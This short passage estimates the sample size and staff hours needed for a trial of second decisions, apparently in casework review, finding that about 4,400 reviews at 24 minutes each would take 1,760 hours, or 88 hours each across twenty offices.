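The trial would need about 2,200 second decisions in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 7 to 5 percent, and more if errors cluster by caseworker or team. At 24 minutes each, the 4,400 decisions would take 1,760 hours. That is probably too much for one office, but twenty offices could share the work at 88 hours each.
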